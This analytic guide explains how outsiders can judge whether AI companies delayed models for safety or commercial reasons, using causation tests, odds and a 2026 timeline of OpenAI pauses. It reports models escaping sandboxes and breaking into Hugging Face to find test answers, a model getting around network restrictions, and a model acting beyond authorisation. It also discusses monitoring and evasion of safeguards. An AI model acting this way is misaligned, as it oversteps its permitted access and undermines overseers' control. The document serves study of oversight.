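# How to tell whether an AI company delayed a model for safety or for commercial reasons

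## What counts as a delay, and why its reason is hard to see from outside

An AI company delays a model when it trains the model, uses it internally or releases it later than it otherwise would have. The company may pause training, keep a finished model to itself, or give only a few chosen users access. Leading companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) often give safety as the reason. They may say, for example, that criminals could use the model to break into computers, or that the company cannot yet control it reliably. Outsiders often suspect a more ordinary reason, such as an unfinished product or a shortage of chips.

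Such claims used to be rare. After OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, no major developer judged a model too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had also both paused some of their training.

A model is delayed if it falls behind the schedule the company would otherwise have followed. For example, a model whose training starts in January is late only if the company had meant to start earlier, and that plan is usually private.

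### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks written by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's development into stages that overlap in practice. What a company can stop, and who would notice, differs a good deal between stages.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, pictures and audio for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A company can postpone a pretraining run or halt it midway without customers noticing, because the models on sale stay the same, as Rojas (2026) pointed out about one such postponement in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Rivals mostly can't tell either. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues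 (2026) count early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the business secrets that disclosure could reveal. The people who would know about a delay are the company's own staff and perhaps whoever rents it the chips.

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. A company can stop some of this training and continue the rest, so the word "pause" is ambiguous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold with no end date, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. *Anthropic pauses some AI training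 following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer and disclosed this only around the start of September. If the two companies had said nothing, probably few people beyond their staff would have known.

Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until a model meets their specifications, so a delay may just be another round, with no clear date on which work stopped. Some outsiders get access before release. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers in Britain and the United States probe unreleased versions of their safety filters. Such testers might learn that a launch had slipped, but the company decides who gets access and what they see.

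A company can also deploy a model internally, meaning that it uses the model itself before or without releasing it to the public. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The word "unreleased" is therefore misleading, because a model the public has never seen may be writing code and helping to build its successor. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that people there debate keeping future ones internal permanently.

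Companies can also restrict internal use. *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI immediately suspended research-cluster jobs in which advanced models might run code. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before it let Mythos act more widely as an agent inside the company, a detail that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls overlooked. The people who notice this kind of stop are the employees who find a tool missing.

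In a restricted release, the company gives the model to chosen users and withholds it from the public. People without access can see that they are excluded, but they cannot try the model and judge the danger for themselves. Delays to a general release are the easiest to spot, because customers, rivals and journalists all notice a missed launch if the company had announced a date. Once the model is out, users and researchers also examine it.

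The earlier in development a company stops work on a model, the fewer people see it happen. A company could pause pretraining and tell nobody. It could also announce a pause that barely changed its plans, and an outsider would have trouble telling how little had changed.

### Five reasons to tell apart

Most explanations for a delay fall under one of these:

- Safety: the company expects the model, or its way of training it, to cause harm. OpenAI gave this reason in August 2026, when it slowed development to overhaul its research and training systems after the hack, as told in Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).
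- Product quality: the model does not work well enough to sell. A coding assistant that loses the thread halfway through a long job would be harmless and still not worth launching.
- Compute limits: compute is the chips and power a company has for training models and for serving them to users. A company might finish a model and find that it can run it for a thousand firms but not for a hundred million people.
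- Legal or government pressure: an authority forbids the release, or the company fears that it will. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, in the account of Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*.
- Publicity: the company expects the delay itself to bring attention or standing. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", which describes an effect and leaves the motive open.

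The reasons for a delay can overlap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that alignment covers both how well a model follows its user's instructions and intentions and how well it keeps to human values. A model that does what its user meant is safer and also easier to sell, so work on alignment can serve both safety and product quality. A company that takes extra weeks "to improve alignment" may have the same people doing both kinds of work, and may not track them separately. Government pressure can also overlap with safety, if officials step in because they fear the model is dangerous.

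### What the company knows and the outsider doesn't

Outsiders would need to know the company's schedule, test results and chip supply to tell whether it delayed a model for safety or commercial reasons, but usually only the company has this information.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare oversight of internal AI use with oversight of older industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must file trial protocols and results before and during testing. AI companies mostly choose what to disclose about the models they use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries about internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that neither law gives officials the underlying test data or an independent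 way to check the summaries. Stix and colleagues (2025), who specialise in the subject, also acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies deploy models internally in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

Companies have reasons for this secrecy other than guilt, such as protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that revealing a large shift of compute towards internal use might make competitors feel compelled to speed up, and that details of a company's safeguards (the filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent misuse) could help someone evade them. They think companies could manage most of these risks by giving sensitive details to auditors and regulators and summaries to the public. Until that happens, outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

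Outsiders also can't simply trust a company's own account, because companies benefit from a reputation for caution. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that the same thing sometimes happens with customers and the media. In September 2026, when both companies were reportedly preparing for public share sales, Nolan described them as competing to look the most attuned to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

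*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. This pressure counts against the cynical view that companies delay models to improve their reputations. A delay can improve a company's reputation but also lose it ground to rivals, so we can't infer much from the reputational benefit until someone has estimated the competitive loss.

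Doubters have interests as well. A rival that keeps releasing models benefits if the public attributes the delay to weakness or marketing, because it would look reckless if the delay was necessary. A critic who has long argued that the industry cannot restrain itself has a weaker case whenever it does. This doesn't make the critics wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's sale of shares. Anyone can check the timing of the IPO, so this is better evidence than the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's judgment, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown was not "genuine". He bases that on his reading of Amodei's essays, and another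 reader could form the opposite impression.

Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). This mixed picture seems more plausible than either extreme.

### Sincerity, cause and effect

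People who argue about a delay are often answering different questions. One is whether the company was sincere, meaning that the people who made the decision believed in the danger they described. Another is whether safety concerns caused the delay, meaning that the work would have gone ahead sooner without them. A third is whether the delay made anyone safer.

The evidence on whether OpenAI was sincere about its reason for pausing in summer 2026 is mostly testimony. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman calls the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and says it forced the company to pause training.

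The breach came first, which supports his account of the cause, but there are other possible causes. OpenAI's tests had also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities, and some people in the industry attributed the decision to the employees' statement. These are all safety reasons of a sort, but they lead to different expectations about next time. A company that stops because of a worrying test result may act before anything goes wrong, whereas one that stops only after a break-in will not.

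The evidence on effects is mixed. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

A company's motive for holding back a model doesn't establish what caused the delay or how much the delay reduced the danger. A company may sincerely fear its model but also lack the chips to release it, in which case the fear didn't change the release date. It may hold a model back purely for attention and still keep a dangerous tool from criminals. Or it may delay out of sincere concern and lose real time, but have little effect on the danger. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part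 2"* that, in his forecasting group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as other research continued, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Safety theatre, also called safety-washing, is the charge that a company takes a safety measure for show and that the measure does little or nothing for safety. Whoever makes the charge has to establish both parts, but in practice people apply the term to almost any doubt. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the delay was safety-washing and suggested that Anthropic might have reached the point in its cycle where pretraining ends and later training begins. That is a doubt about what caused the pause. If that were true, the company would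 have lost no time, whatever its leaders believed about the danger.

### Who needs the answer

Regulators have to decide whether voluntary restraint is enough. Karpf thinks it isn't, arguing that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. The case for compulsion would be somewhat weaker if delays reliably followed from safety findings, and stronger if they followed chip deliveries and launch calendars. Regulators also need to know whether delays protect anyone, because even a sincere delay is a poor model for a law if it doesn't.

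Investors care mainly about why a model is delayed. A company that holds back a good model for safety can still earn from it later, but if the model is disappointing, or there are too few chips to run it, investors have to revise their revenue forecasts. The share price alone can't reveal the reason, because it reflects the beliefs of investors, who are also outsiders.

Customers must choose between waiting and switching to a competitor, so they want to know how long the cause of a delay will last. The reason also matters to those who run banks or hospitals. If a company withholds a model because it is good at finding security holes, and the danger is real, these customers should patch their systems before attackers get similar models.

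The company's sincerity matters most to employees, because they have to decide whether to stay. Some told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Employees are also among the few people who could recognize a false reason, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up. California's SB 53 gives covered employees whistleblower protection, but Kwon and Casper found none in New York's RAISE Act.

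## Set out the rival reasons and what each one predicts

A company that wants to release a model has to wait until several conditions hold. The model must be safe enough by the company's own standard and good enough to sell, the company must have the chips to run it, and the law must allow it. The company meets each condition on some date, and it can release the model on the latest of them:

release date = latest of the safety, quality, compute and legal dates

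To find the delay due to safety, leave out the safety date and see when the company could have released the model anyway:

delay due to safety = release date − latest of the quality, compute and legal dates

Here are three cases, with invented dates:

| Case | Legal | Quality | Compute | Safety | Release | Delay due to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comes last | 1 Feb | 1 Mar | 15 Mar | 26 Apr | 26 Apr | 42 days |
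| Chips come last | 1 Feb | 1 Mar | 10 May | 26 Apr | 10 May | 0 days |
| Safety and chips tie | 1 Feb | 1 Mar | 26 Apr | 26 Apr | 26 Apr | 0 days |

When safety is the last thing holding up the model, the company could otherwise have released it on 15 March, so safety accounts for six weeks of the delay. Safety is then the binding constraint, because removing it alone would have brought the release forward.

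Now suppose the chips arrive on 10 May instead. The safety team is just as worried as before, and the company can sincerely say that it won't release the model until the safeguards are in place. But it couldn't have released the model before 10 May anyway, so the safety concern adds no delay. Construction planners would call the spare fortnight between 26 April and 10 May "float". The Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a guide to disputes over late building projects, defines float as the time by which work can shift without delaying completion.

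Publicity has no date in this model because no company has to wait for it. If a company has met all four conditions and still delays the release to attract attention, publicity accounts for the delay after the last condition was met.

The same subtraction works for training. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November 2026 to January counts as a six-week safety delay only if the company had the chips, data and code to start in November.

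The model treats the dates as independent, but a company that knows it must wait for one thing may stop hurrying with the others. Builders call this pacing. *Concurrent Delays and Pacing in Construction Contractor Delay Claims* describes contractors who, when accused of causing a delay, reply that they slowed down only because the client was already holding up the project. Similarly, an AI company with no chips until May has little reason to finish its safety tests in March. If the tests end on 9 May, they will look like a cause of the delay, although the company could have finished them weeks earlier. The formula should therefore use the date on which the company could have finished the safety work if it had not been waiting for anything else.

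The safety date also depends on a standard the company sets for itself. Amodei writes, in an essay passage StanislavKrym quotes, that Anthropic decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Raising the standard makes the safety date later even if the model hasn't changed. That is still a safety delay if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, but a company that already expected to wait could raise its standard without giving anything up.

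### Why "it was both" leaves the shares open

Leaving out one reason and checking whether the release date changes is a version of the but-for test. Courts use this test to ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. An event can have several but-for causes. A jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives the example of a collision between a driver who ran a red light and one who failed to signal a turn. If either had driven properly, the cars would not have collided.

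Delays can work this way too. Suppose a company's safeguards include a second model that checks every answer, so a safe release needs twice as many chips. The company can serve the model alone from 15 March but can't serve it with the checker until 26 April. Dropping the checker would have brought the release forward by 42 days, and so would doubling the chips. Safety and compute each account for the whole delay, so adding their effects gives 84 days, twice the actual delay.

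Epidemiologists are used to totals above 100%. *The causal pie model* retells an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights at home need a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. They won't work if any one of these is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

In a tie, the total is too low instead. Suppose the safeguards and the chips both become ready on 26 April, and neither depends on the other. Removing only the safety concern or only the chip shortage saves no days, because the other still holds up the release. Under the but-for test, then, neither reason caused any of the 56-day wait after the product was ready. Such a delay is overdetermined, meaning it has two or more reasons that would each have been sufficient alone.

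The standard example in law is two fires that merge and burn down a house, either of which would have destroyed it alone. Judges have found it absurd to say that neither fire was a cause. Some legal theorists therefore use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Both fires count as causes under this test, and so do both reasons for the delay.

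So "it was both" can mean that the delay needed both reasons, or that either would have been enough. If new chips arrive early, the company with the compute-heavy checker can release its model at once, but the company with two independent problems still has to wait for its safeguards.

Exact ties are rare, but partial overlaps are common, and experts disagree about how to count them. The Society of Construction Law gives an example in which a builder's own problem will push completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after the problem starts, the client orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both caused the delay during that fortnight. On the other, only the builder did, because the building was already going to be later than that. The Society recommends the second view but warns that an appeal court might take a different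 approach. The formula for safety delays also follows the second view, so a safety problem that clears up before the chips arrive is counted as causing no delay.

Courts don't share a single definition of overlapping delay either. *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England*, by the law firm CMS, says English tribunals will most likely look for causes of "approximately equal causative potency", which requires someone to judge how strong each cause was. CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in the US* describes a simpler American test, under which each delay must have been enough to hold up the project on its own. People who argue about these definitions usually have dated schedules and site records. Outsiders judging an AI company have much less evidence, so they can't expect to calculate precisely what percentage of a delay was due to safety.

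A more modest approach is to credit each period of a delay to the combination of reasons that applied during it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does something similar for illness. Shares for single exposures can add up to more than 100%, so the method gives weights to groups of causes that act together, and these weights add up to exactly 100%. In the case where safety comes last, 56 days pass between the product being ready and the release. The company lacked both chips and safeguards for the first 14 days, and lacked only safeguards for the other 42. This describes the whole delay without dividing the first 14 days between the two reasons.

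Companies tend to rank their reasons by weight in the decision, which doesn't show whether each one lengthened the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining "primarily" to improve security and alignment, which leaves room for other reasons. Under the jury instruction, a but-for cause need not be the primary one. Conversely, a company's main reason may add no days to the delay if a lesser one would have held the model back just as long.

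The but-for test also doesn't specify what to imagine in place of the thing removed. "Without the safety concern" could describe a company that does no safety testing or one that tests this model as it tested the last. The second is usually the better comparison, because routine testing is already part of a company's normal schedule. Even then, the dates will be rough. If the safety work seems to have finished about ten days after the chips arrived, and either estimate could be off by two weeks, an outsider can't tell which of the two held up the release.

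### What each reason predicts

An outsider rarely has all four dates and must work backwards from what is visible. The Society of Construction Law distinguishes methods that start from a suspected cause and look for its effect from methods that start from the delay and look for whatever might have caused it. For delays examined long afterwards, it reports that people generally consider the latter more reliable, because they take in every possible cause. For AI, that means listing what each reason would lead us to expect before looking at the company's explanation:

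| Reason | Timing | Who keeps access | What the company does meanwhile | What ends the delay | What insiders say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Starts after a bad test result or an incident | Few people, with limits on staff too; perhaps defenders who need the model | Moves staff and chips to safeguards, then tests again | New safeguards or better test results | Safety staff asked for the delay and others objected |
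| Product quality | Starts after weak scores or poor trials | Staff and friendly testers | Keeps training and fixing the model | The model does ordinary tasks better | The model disappointed them |
| Compute limits | Starts when demand surges or chips arrive late | A few users, often those who pay most | Rations its other products and rents chips | More chips, or a version that is cheaper to run | Teams are competing for chips |
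| Legal or government pressure | Starts near an order, a deadline or a warning | Whoever the authorities allow, perhaps by country | Negotiates and prepares documents | Permission, or a change in the rules | Lawyers or officials set the date |
| Publicity | Falls near a share sale, an event or a rival's launch | Prominent users who will talk about it | Gives interviews while the technical work hardly changes | Attention fades or a rival catches up | The model was ready |

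These are tendencies, so a safety delay may not match every cell. The useful observations are those that one reason predicts and its rivals don't. For example, Scientific American reported that Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations for cybersecurity testing. This fits a safety concern, but we would also expect a company short of chips to limit access to a small group. It would be stronger evidence of a safety reason if the company turned away rich customers who had no defensive use for the model and accepted poorer ones who did.

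Timing often fits several reasons as well. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that this was one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company looking for attention might choose that day. But if OpenAI had planned to launch the model at the conference, a last-minute decision made for safety would have come at about the same time. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, so the timing could have been political. The date alone does little to show which explanation is right.

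We can learn more from a company's condition for ending a delay, provided that somebody can check it. When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Amodei said Anthropic could extend its delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both statements fit the safety row better than a fixed date would, but they are easy to make because the company decides when it is confident or satisfied. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic kept its chips idle past January while its safety work was unfinished.

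The end of the Mythos delay shows that safety and commercial reasons can predict the same event. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management there, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails". The model came with new safeguards that block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases an older, less powerful model answers instead. Goldman (2026) noted that the release also came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, when a strong new product would have been especially welcome. To tell which reason explains the timing, an outsider would need to know when the safeguards were ready. If they already worked in April, safety can't explain why the public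 waited until June.

Insiders know more about why a model was delayed, but the first to comment is usually a spokesperson. For GPT-6.1 Astra, this was Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers may not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions either, so her account fits the safety row and, to some extent, the quality row. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but said outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, added that people could not tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

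### Combining the evidence with odds

Most real delays will produce evidence on both sides. One way to combine it is to start with odds and multiply them by a number for each piece of evidence:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the explanation seemed, compared with its rivals, before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

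Suppose a company postpones a model by two months and blames safety. We want to know whether safety was the binding constraint, and we start at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. All the numbers here are invented:

| Evidence | Chance if safety was binding | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose access to the model too | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 2 |
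| An employee tells a newspaper that the safety team stopped the launch | 50% | 25% | 2 | 3 to 1 |
| The company releases the model in the week its new data centre opens | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 1 to 1 |

The result is an even chance. Someone more cynical, who started at 1 to 10, would end at 1 to 5. The evidence doubled the odds for both people, so they would know that their remaining disagreement came from their starting points.

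Suppose that three newspapers carry the employee's story. Once the employee has talked to one newspaper, the others will probably repeat the story whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio for each repetition is close to 1. If we treated the three reports as independent, we would multiply by 2 three times instead of once, and the final odds would be 4 to 1. The probability that safety was binding would rise from 50% to 80% even though nobody had learned anything new. A second employee with direct knowledge would add some evidence, though less than the first if the two had discussed the matter.

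Readers can easily mistake one source for several in real coverage. Beaumont wrote about GPT-6.1 Astra for the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories many outlets reprint, and relied on Jain's statement for OpenAI's reasons. The story also appeared in the Winnipeg Free Press, in the Irish Examiner as *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, and on the website of the radio station KCLU as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*. A search brings up several outlets and headlines, but they all rely on the same executive's statement. The Wall Street Journal had reported the delay first and may have had other sources, so its article is worth considering separately.

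Different kinds of evidence can depend on each other too. In the invented case, the data centre's opening suggests that the company was short of chips, and a company short of chips might well take a model away from its own staff to save capacity. If, without a binding safety concern, that raises the chance of staff losing access from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio for the loss of access falls from 3 to 1.5, and the final odds are 1 to 2, the same as at the start. The weight of each new piece of evidence therefore depends on how surprising it would be given everything already counted.

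The numbers will always be guesses, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong and makes it easy to see whether a different guess would change the conclusion.

### The delays that nobody announces

Past delays are the natural source for the prior odds, but outsiders mostly know of the ones that companies chose to announce or couldn't hide. A company may also describe a safety problem as a product problem. If a coding assistant keeps deleting files it was told to leave alone, for example, the company can say that it is "improving reliability". Counts of delays blamed on performance will therefore include some delays caused by safety problems.

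Nobody knows how many such cases there are in AI, but researchers have measured something similar for medicines. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't review or approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and researchers inside the agency can compare these letters with what the companies tell the public. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters from 2008 to 2017 in which the agency refused to begin a full review. Companies disclosed the existence of 16. The letters gave 196 reasons concerning safety or effectiveness, and companies made 11 of those public.

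Companies that do announce a rejection also omitted 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to a 2015 analysis cited by the agency. Seven of the rejection letters in that analysis reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and The Rheumatologist notes that only one press release mentioned this. The FDA began publishing many of its rejection letters in 2025. PharmaVoice reports that the published letters revealed discrepancies between what the drugmaker Corcept had told investors about a rejection and what the agency had written.

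AI companies may behave differently from drugmakers because their incentives differ. A drugmaker gains nothing by announcing that its product might kill people, whereas an AI company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising how capable it is. We might therefore expect AI companies to announce dangers that make their models look capable and keep quiet about embarrassing ones, such as a model that misleads its users. OpenAI's statement on GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, because OpenAI admitted that the model does things nobody authorised. But we can't tell from one counterexample how many embarrassing problems went unannounced, and there is no collection of official letters to check the companies' statements against.

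Suppose the industry had 40 delays, and safety was the binding constraint in 10. Companies announce 6 of those 10 as safety delays, and they also give safety as the reason for 3 of the other 30. Six of the nine announced safety delays are therefore real, so someone judging a new announcement should start from odds of 2 to 1 that it is true. Estimating how often safety holds up a model requires all 40 delays, and gives a rate of one in four. The public can't identify four of the ten real cases as safety delays, so nobody can study how the companies handled them.

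What companies disclose may also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In the study by Chahal and colleagues, companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to list its shares. Investors in a listed company can sue if it hides important news. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public and then announce more safety delays than before, part of the increase may be delays of a kind they used to keep private.

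## Establish what stopped, when, and against which schedule

The first practical step is to write down what happened, before asking why. A useful record answers these questions:

- What stopped, and what carried on?
- When did the stop begin and end?
- What set it off, and when did the company learn of that?
- Who made the decision?
- When did the company tell the public?
- What would the company have done otherwise, and by what date?

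It is better to leave an answer blank than to guess, because blanks show which later conclusions will be shaky. OpenAI's two pauses of 2026 are a good case to practise on. Some answers about them are still blank, even though OpenAI published several long accounts.

### A timeline of OpenAI's pauses

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many of them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but the models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They had the affected service repaired, and testing resumed. Within days the models got out again and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers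 to a test.

In the second, smaller incident, on 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, said the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run after two and a half hours.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
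|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models reaching the internet without permission |
| Early July | OpenAI repairs the affected service after an outage and resumes testing |
| From 11 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models are responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
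| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its upcoming model Astra may have reached the highest cyber-risk level |
| 18 August | OpenAI publishes its account of the slowdown |
| 26 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| Early September | OpenAI announces Astra to the public |
| 20 September | A model in training gets around its network restrictions |
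| 25 September | OpenAI discloses this incident and a second pause |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

Some of these dates have to be inferred. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the summer slowdown started. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, and by 18 August it was describing the two-week pause in the past tense. The pause must therefore have begun between 20 July and 4 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) puts the start in late July, which is consistent with that range.

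The September pause lasted 11 days. It would have ended on 1 October if it began with the incident on 20 September, or on 6 October if it began with the announcement on 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 23 October. Counting from the announcement of the pause to the announcement of the resumption would overstate its length as 28 days. Some of the work may have restarted later than the rest, so the 11-day figure probably doesn't apply to every job that stopped.

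OpenAI told the public about the first pause roughly three weeks after it began, and about the second within five days of the incident.

### What stopped and what carried on

The summer "pause" was at least four separate stops, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the jobs one by one.
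- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended.
- It kept many Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with the safety and alignment work.

These stops had different lengths and possibly different causes. Headlines about a two-week pause described only the second stop, which was already over. The third stop had no end date. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

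OpenAI continued the smaller training runs, other research and its work on customer products, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in its August account. If its next model was still in pretraining in late July, a two-week break in reinforcement learning might not have delayed it.

In September OpenAI stopped more of the work on its best models. CCTV reported that it had stopped training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference means running a model, during or after training). Customers kept their access to released products, and OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September, during the pause.

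An outsider would also want to know where the freed chips and staff went. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. If the chips went to smaller experiments that improved the next model, the company lost less than the word "pause" suggests, and less than if it had used them to attack its own sandboxes in search of security holes.

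### Who made the decision

OpenAI's accounts mostly use "we", which doesn't identify who made a decision. In a September post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI wrote that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The statement doesn't identify those people. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was drawing up clearer rules for who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, so the rules in force in July were probably vague.

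The September case involved two decisions. Reviewers responding to an alert ended a single run within hours, much as OpenAI's August rules required. Someone then extended the stop to all work of that kind on the most capable models. The first decision is weak evidence of the company's motives, because staff were following a procedure. The second was a judgment call, and whoever made it would know the most about why the pause happened.

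### The missing schedule

To measure a delay, an outsider needs to know the schedule the company would have followed without the stop. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that it had planned its largest run and put it on hold, but an outsider would also need the planned start date. On 26 August, the run was already 25 days late if OpenAI had meant to start it on 1 August, but not yet late if it had meant to start in October.

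Outsiders can look for substitutes for the missing plan, though each has weaknesses.

Nobody could spot a two-week delay from OpenAI's release dates alone, because the gaps between its recent models are too uneven. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 and announced Astra in early September, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. By 28 September it had another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, close enough to release that holding it back was news. The first gap was two or three months, and the second would have been less than one.

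The choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as late. Suppose a company's last three releases came 9, 12 and 15 weeks after the one before, and the next comes after 14 weeks. The new model is five weeks late by the shortest gap, two weeks late by the average and a week early by the longest. A company that wants credit for delaying will prefer to use the shortest gap, and a sceptic will prefer the longest.

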